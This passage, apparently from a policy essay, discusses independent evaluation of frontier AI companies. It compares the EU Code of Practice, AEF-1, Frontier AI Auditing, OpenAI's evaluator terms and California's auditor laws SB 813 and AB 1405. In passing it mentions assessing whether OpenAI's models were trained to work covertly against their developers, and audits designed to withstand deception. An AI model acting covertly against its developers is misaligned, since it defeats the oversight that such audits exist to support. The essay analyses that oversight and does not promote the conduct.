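One of the four claims Apollo has to assess is that training did not encourage OpenAI's models to work covertly against their developers. Evidence from part of one model's training can't establish this for the other models, however large the run. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo should either narrow the claim to that run or report that it could not reach a conclusion, which Nightingale expects it will probably have to do.

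Contracts could prevent some of these disputes by listing the evidence the evaluator needs for each claim. Both sides could also keep a dated record of every access request and reply, so that readers would not have to choose between conflicting accounts of the negotiation.

### What current standards ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories commit to using independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and 47 co-authors, defines four levels of assurance based on how deep and continuous the examination is. The White House accord of September 2026 names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business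 Standard's *US AI accord*.

| Document | What it asks of the client | What it asks of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Use external evaluators, with exceptions | Independence and suitable qualifications |
| AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard | Enough time, often at least 20 business days | Work that meets its minimum conditions |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Deep, secure access to non-public information | Anything from a time-limited audit at the lowest level to continuous checks that can withstand deception at the highest |
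| OpenAI's 2025 terms and 2026 playbook | Deeper access where a test needs it, and pay that doesn't depend on results | Detailed reporting of methods, and OpenAI's approval before publication |
| White House accord | Work with an external auditor or evaluator | An assessment of whether the company's controls work |

The documents differ most in who decides when access is sufficient. Under OpenAI's terms, the company decides. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead ties the level of assurance an evaluator can offer to how much it was able to see. This seems better, because a company that withholds information has to accept a weaker endorsement.

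### Payment from elsewhere and a body to oversee evaluators

Paying auditors from a central fund was part of the package of reforms that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or model credits, and some decline payment. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's cooperation, as METR acknowledged after its investigation at OpenAI.

On 18 November, an expert panel convened by California's governor recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This could relieve more of the pressure on auditors than changing who pays them, since they would no longer need a company's goodwill to get their next assignment. The panel apparently expects companies to keep paying, because it also proposed a surcharge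 on the fees they pay auditors to fund public computing resources. It recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical expertise.

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September with OpenAI's support. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register. After an executive order brought the dates forward, the state has until 1 December 2027 to open the register, and only registered auditors can sell covered audits from 1 January 2029. Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

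Several rules in AB 1405, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would suit any evaluation contract. Auditors have to describe material gaps in the evidence and access they had. They can't audit their own work, or assign anyone who had major responsibility for the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the previous 12 months. Reasonable payment from the audited company doesn't by itself count as a conflict of interest. AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not cover a test of dangerous capabilities that a company commissions for its own purposes.

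An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The law as passed only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

Auditors must also keep the documents that show the basis of their results for at least ten years. This is far longer than it took to discover Irregular's fault, but the wording might not cover every transcript or the configuration behind each run. A principal that wants those records should name them in its contract.

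AB 1405 lets the state agency investigate an auditor after someone reports a violation, but it doesn't create regular inspections like those of the US audit regulator. This is a serious weakness for overseeing AI evaluators, because when an evaluator reads transcripts carelessly, the people harmed rarely know enough to complain. The auditor's own employees may be the only people who do, and the law protects them if they report misconduct.

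The November recommendations would go further and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, with baseline standards set by the state, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They have no legal force yet, but California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.
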